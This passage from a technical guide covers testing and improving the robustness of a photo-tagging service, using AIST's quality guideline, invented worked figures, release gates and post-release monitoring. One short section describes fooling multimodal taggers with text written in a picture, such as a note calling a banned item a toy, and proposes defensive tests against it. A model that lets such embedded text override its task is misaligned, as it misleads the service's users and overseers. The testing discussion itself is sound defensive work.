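| 1 | 3 | Guarantee a certain stability for data outside the dataset |
| 2 to 4 | 3, with additions | AIST has yet to decide the additions |

AIST acknowledges that the techniques for stability level 3 are still at the research stage. A provider therefore has no complete set of requirements to follow if its service's errors could cause considerable damage that nobody can prevent.

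In the third edition, stability level 1 covers only general methods against overfitting, which means fitting the training data so closely that the model does badly on other data. Tests with slightly altered data start at level 2. The fourth edition already recommends a noise test at level 1, so a provider relying on the English text could skip that test.

Human review greatly lowers the safety level. If a wrong claim decision would cause considerable damage, a tagger without a reviewer is at level 2, and one whose output a person always checks is at 0.2. The lower level makes sense for wrong tags, but less sense for missed damage if the reviewer sees only the pictures the service has tagged. For misses, the insurer should use the column for unavoidable damage.

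AIST also grades performance, and if a contract specifies a performance figure, the provider needs at least stability level 2. A photo app whose errors cause no damage would therefore move up a level if its provider promised 90% accuracy on blurred pictures. This is odd, because such a promise does not make attacks more likely. Unless someone has a reason to fool the tagger, the provider would do better to test more kinds of blur.

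Use classes help to choose the test conditions, and AIST's levels determine the kind of evidence needed, but neither sets a pass mark. AIST requires the provider to set and record its own limits on errors before testing, and allows different limits for false positives and false negatives.

### Which weakness to fix first

Suppose a provider runs a photo search service (all figures in this example are invented). It defines accuracy as the share of test pictures that receive all the right tags from an agreed list and no wrong ones. Accuracy on clear pictures is 95%. In a trial, people stopped trusting the search when more than one picture in ten had a wrong or missing tag, so the provider sets an accuracy floor of 90% for each kind of moderate corruption. "Moderate" means a severity that nine in ten of the affected uploads do not exceed. The 90% floor is more lenient than the reliability distance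 of Hu and colleagues, which allows no loss.

| Condition | Accuracy | Shortfall | Share of uploads | Cost over all uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 91% | None | 40% | 0 |
| Low light | 88% | 2 points | 5% | 0.10 points |
| Motion blur | 84% | 6 points | 2% | 0.12 points |

Multiplying the shortfall for each condition by that condition's share of uploads gives the proportion of uploads wrongly tagged because of the shortfall. In every 100,000 uploads, this is 120 pictures for blur and 100 for low light, so blur ranks first by a small margin.

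A higher cost of error in one use can reverse the order. Suppose a fifth of the dark uploads come from an insurer whose customers photograph damage at night, and that an error there costs three times as much as one in photo search. The average error in low light then costs

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

times as much, which raises the weighted cost of low light to 0.14 and puts it ahead of blur. The order changes as soon as an insurance error costs more than twice as much as a search error.

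The order also depends on the baseline. Measured from the 95% on clear pictures, the loss is 7 × 5% = 0.35 points for low light, 11 × 2% = 0.22 points for blur, and 4 × 40% = 1.6 points for compression. Compression causes by far the largest loss even though it meets the floor. The shortfall is the right measure for meeting the requirement, but once every condition meets the floor, the provider should probably work on compression next.

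A difference of 0.02 points is also much smaller than the likely error in the estimates. If the provider found 20 blurred pictures in a sample of 1,000 uploads, the true share could be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%, which puts the loss from blur between 0.07 and 0.18 points. The provider could examine more uploads, but it has to fix both problems before release, so it might as well start with the one that is cheaper to fix.

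### Collecting the right pictures

The provider needs to collect examples of rare conditions deliberately. AIST gives the example of an event that occurs once in a million inputs. Getting 100 training examples from an unbiased sample would take 100 million inputs. Blur is much more common, but a random sample would still need about 50,000 uploads to yield 1,000 blurred ones. The provider can use blur-detection software to find more, but will mostly find the kinds of blur that the software recognises.

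AIST warns that giving rare cases extra weight in training can make the model worse on other cases and lower its average performance. The provider should therefore record how common each condition really is, test each condition separately, and weight the results by those shares to calculate the overall score.

Labellers need written rules before they start, because inconsistent labels harm both training and testing. AIST mentions rules on the size and distance of objects and on how to treat overlapping ones. In a blurred picture, a labeller may not be able to tell whether a brown streak is a dog. If the phone took several pictures in a row, the labeller could label the sharpest one and apply that label to the others.

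The pictures should also vary in ways unrelated to the corruption. Microsoft warns that a custom model may base its predictions on arbitrary characteristics that the training images share. If most of the dark pictures show concerts, the model may learn to tag any dark picture as a concert. Including pictures of dark kitchens and brightly lit concerts would help prevent this.

### What improves robustness

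The easiest improvements require no training. For example, Microsoft suggests restricting the tags to those an application needs. A pet app that ignores all non-animal tags will never show its users a false "bicycle". Customers can also train their own model. The transparency note still recommends doing this with the customisation feature of Image Analysis, which Microsoft retired on 31 March 2025 in favour of a separate product, Custom Vision.

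Augmentation means adding altered copies of pictures to the training set. It often improves performance on the kinds of alterations used, but the gains can be limited. The ResNet-50 retrained on corrupted images still performed much worse than people, and the drone detectors retrained on darkened pictures did no better on real night pictures. The provider should therefore include real dark and blurred uploads in the training set rather than rely on filters alone.

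In adversarial training, the provider generates pictures designed to fool the model and trains it to answer them correctly. This usually costs some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Suppose it costs 3 points there and raises accuracy on attacked pictures from 0 to 50%. If *x* is the share of uploads that are attacks, the provider breaks even when

50*x* = 3(1 − *x*), so *x* ≈ 5.7%

Few photo libraries face that many attacks. A filter for banned images might, and each successful attack on it does more harm, so the trade-off is easier to justify there. However, adversarial training does not reliably protect against everyday changes to images. RLAT, an adversarially trained model, did badly in Hu and colleagues' contrast test.

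A larger pretrained model is probably the best starting point for a general tagging service, because it can improve performance under many conditions at once, including some that nobody thought to test. Microsoft attributes many of the quality improvements in version 4.0 to Florence, a model trained on billions of pairs of text and images. The best current models also did well on LAION-C's artificial distortions. But an attacker may have tampered with a model that comes from an outside supplier. AIST advises checking whether the model is authentic, whether its supplier is trustworthy, and how the supplier trained it.

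As in eye screening, refusing poor pictures can raise the reported accuracy without improving the model. AIST's measures for a service in operation include detecting and rejecting inputs that the model is likely to get wrong. Suppose the hypothetical service gets 94% of the less blurred half of blurred uploads right and 74% of the more blurred half, which averages 84%. If it refuses the more blurred half, its accuracy on the blurred uploads it accepts is 94%, well above the floor, but the share of all blurred uploads that get the right tags falls from 84% to 47%.

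Refusal makes more sense when someone can take another picture. If nine in ten of the refused customers sent a clear replacement, about 90% of the original uploads would end up with the right tags:

0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 0.9 × 95% ≈ 90%

The rental company could get a replacement picture while the customer is still standing by the car. A photo library usually can't, because the moment in the picture, such as a dog running, has passed. Under the requirement, refused pictures should therefore count as failures unless a usable replacement arrives.

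### Models that take pictures and text

Providers can now build a tagger on a multimodal model, which takes a picture together with written instructions. When testing such a tagger, the provider should treat the instructions as part of the tagger's version, because rewording them can change the tags. It also has to decide in advance whether a tag such as "puppy" counts as correct when the label is "dog".

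Corruption can push these models' answers in both directions, so the provider should count changed answers as well as wrong ones. Partly hidden objects may also need a separate test, because such models fell far short of people in *GestaltBench*.

If a model can read text, attackers have another way to fool it, because writing in a picture may change the tags. For example, someone could photograph a banned item next to a note labeling it a toy. The provider can easily test for this by adding misleading signs and labels to ordinary pictures and comparing the tags before and after. It should also test pictures altered to fool openly available models, since such attacks often work on other models too.

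AIST has published a separate guideline for this kind of system, *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026). It is voluntary, like the older one, and is written for companies that develop systems using generative AI.

### Retesting and the release gate

Fixing one condition can damage another. In the hypothetical example, the provider first retrains the model mainly on blurred pictures, then tries again with a more balanced set:

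| Condition | Share of uploads | Original | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 53% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Compression | 40% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Low light | 5% | 88.0% | 89.5% | 91.5% |
| Motion blur | 2% | 84.0% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| All uploads | 100% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 93.4% |

The first retraining improves performance on blurred images by 7.5 points but makes the service worse overall, because performance on compressed images falls below the floor and compression affects 20 times as many uploads as blur. A provider that tested only blur would miss this decline. The second version is slightly worse on blur but better overall.

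A release gate is a set of conditions that a new version must meet before customers get it. The provider could require these:

- Each corruption meets the 90% floor at 95% confidence.
- Accuracy on clear pictures falls by no more than 0.5 points.
- No more than 2% of all pictures go from right to wrong.
- Refused pictures count as failures.
- The provider has checked the recommended thresholds again for each main use.

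With 2,000 independent test pictures for each corruption, the confidence condition requires at least 1,823 correct answers, or about 91.2%. After the second retraining, the model passes on all three corruptions. The original version's 91% on compression would have fallen just short.

The limit on newly wrong answers serves much the same purpose as prediction-preservation. Accuracy on clear pictures fell by only 0.2 points, but this could mean that 2% went from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right. In that case, 20,000 photographs in a library of a million clear ones would lose their correct tags. AIST notes that industrial users may find it hard to accept that something that used to work no longer does, even if overall quality is the same or better. The provider could keep the old tags on old photographs, but searches would then mix tags from two versions.

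The test must also cover the model that customers will use. Developers often compress a model after testing to make it faster or cheaper to run, and AIST warns that this can change its quality. The provider should run the final test on the compressed model, through the same interface that customers use.

AIST describes a release with several gates, in which the system first runs under human supervision with a lower required quality level and runs unsupervised only after passing a stricter gate. The photo app could start by showing new tags as suggestions that users accept or reject. Their responses would also reveal mistakes on pictures unlike any in the test set.

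If a version fails, AIST's process allows the provider to change the model, the training data or the requirements themselves. As with AESIA's method, a team under pressure could therefore lower the requirements instead of improving the model. To prevent this, someone outside the team should approve any change to the requirements and record the reason, and the new version should then be tested on a new set of pictures.

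### Training to the test

A serious objection to all of this is that a provider can train on the exact corruptions in a published list. The service may then pass with simulated blur and still fail on real blur. How much this matters depends on the condition. If nearly all uploads use the same kind of JPEG compression, training on that compression solves the real problem. But hands shake and dogs run in countless ways, and any simulation of motion blur covers only some of them.

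The usual remedy is to leave some conditions out of training. The provider might train on camera shake and have a separate team test on moving subjects against a sharp background. Suppose the two tests were about equally hard for the service before training, and it now scores 91% on camera shake and 86% on moving subjects. The 5-point gap roughly measures how much of the improvement is specific to camera shake. The provider should publish both scores.

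A held-out test becomes less reliable the more developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose they train 20 equally good versions, test each on 2,000 pictures and release the one with the highest score. If the true accuracy is 90% and the errors are independent, that score will, by chance, overstate the version's accuracy by about 1.25 percentage points on average. Testing all the versions on the same pictures reduces the effect but does not remove it. The developers should choose a version using one set of pictures, keep another for the final test, and replace both regularly.

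Real user pictures are the best check on whether the simulations were realistic, but the results are harder to interpret. A dark upload has no bright version for comparison, and people photograph different things at night. A low score on dark uploads might come from the darkness or from the subjects, such as a large number of concerts. The provider could separate these two effects by paying people to photograph the same scenes with the lights on and off.

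Privacy limits the supply of real pictures. Microsoft evaluates its models partly on pictures donated by customers, and advises its customers to use only data they have consent to use. People who agree to share their pictures may differ from those who refuse, and may hold back some pictures, such as those of their children. AIST adds that if the data needed for quality checks turn out to be unavailable in operation, the whole argument for the system's quality may fail. The provider should therefore settle consent before it designs the monitoring.

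The most effective safeguard may be a private test set. An insurer could label 500 claims pictures and run them through every new version of the service without telling the provider which pictures they are. The provider then couldn't single them out for training, though the contract has to forbid it from storing and reusing what customers send. Labelling would take the insurer a few days, and the test would also show whether its threshold still works.

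### Monitoring after release

The provider can track some warning signs without labels: the share of uploads that are dark, blurred or heavily compressed, the share that get no tag above the threshold, and the share it refuses. Changes in these figures can change the priorities even when the model stays the same. If the app starts accepting video frames and the share of blurred uploads rises from 2% to 6%, each point of accuracy lost on blurred images lowers overall accuracy by three times as much as before.

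Microsoft recommends a feedback channel for the people who rely on the results. This works better for wrong tags than for missing ones, because someone who searches for "dog" sees a cat that was wrongly tagged as a dog but not a dog that the service failed to tag. To find missing tags, the provider has to label a sample of uploads regularly. A random sample of 400 would contain only about eight blurred pictures, so the provider should sample each condition separately. Even 200 blurred pictures give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a monthly check of this size would reveal a large drop in performance but not a slow decline. Combining the results of several months would show the decline, as long as the model has not changed in between.

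When the provider retrains the model on new uploads, AIST requires it at level 2 to repeat the original tests before each update. At level 3, the provider must use operational data, the original test set and a regularly updated test set. Even a modest photo service would benefit from using all three. The original set shows whether the new version has lost an old ability, and the updated set shows whether the service can handle the pictures people take now.
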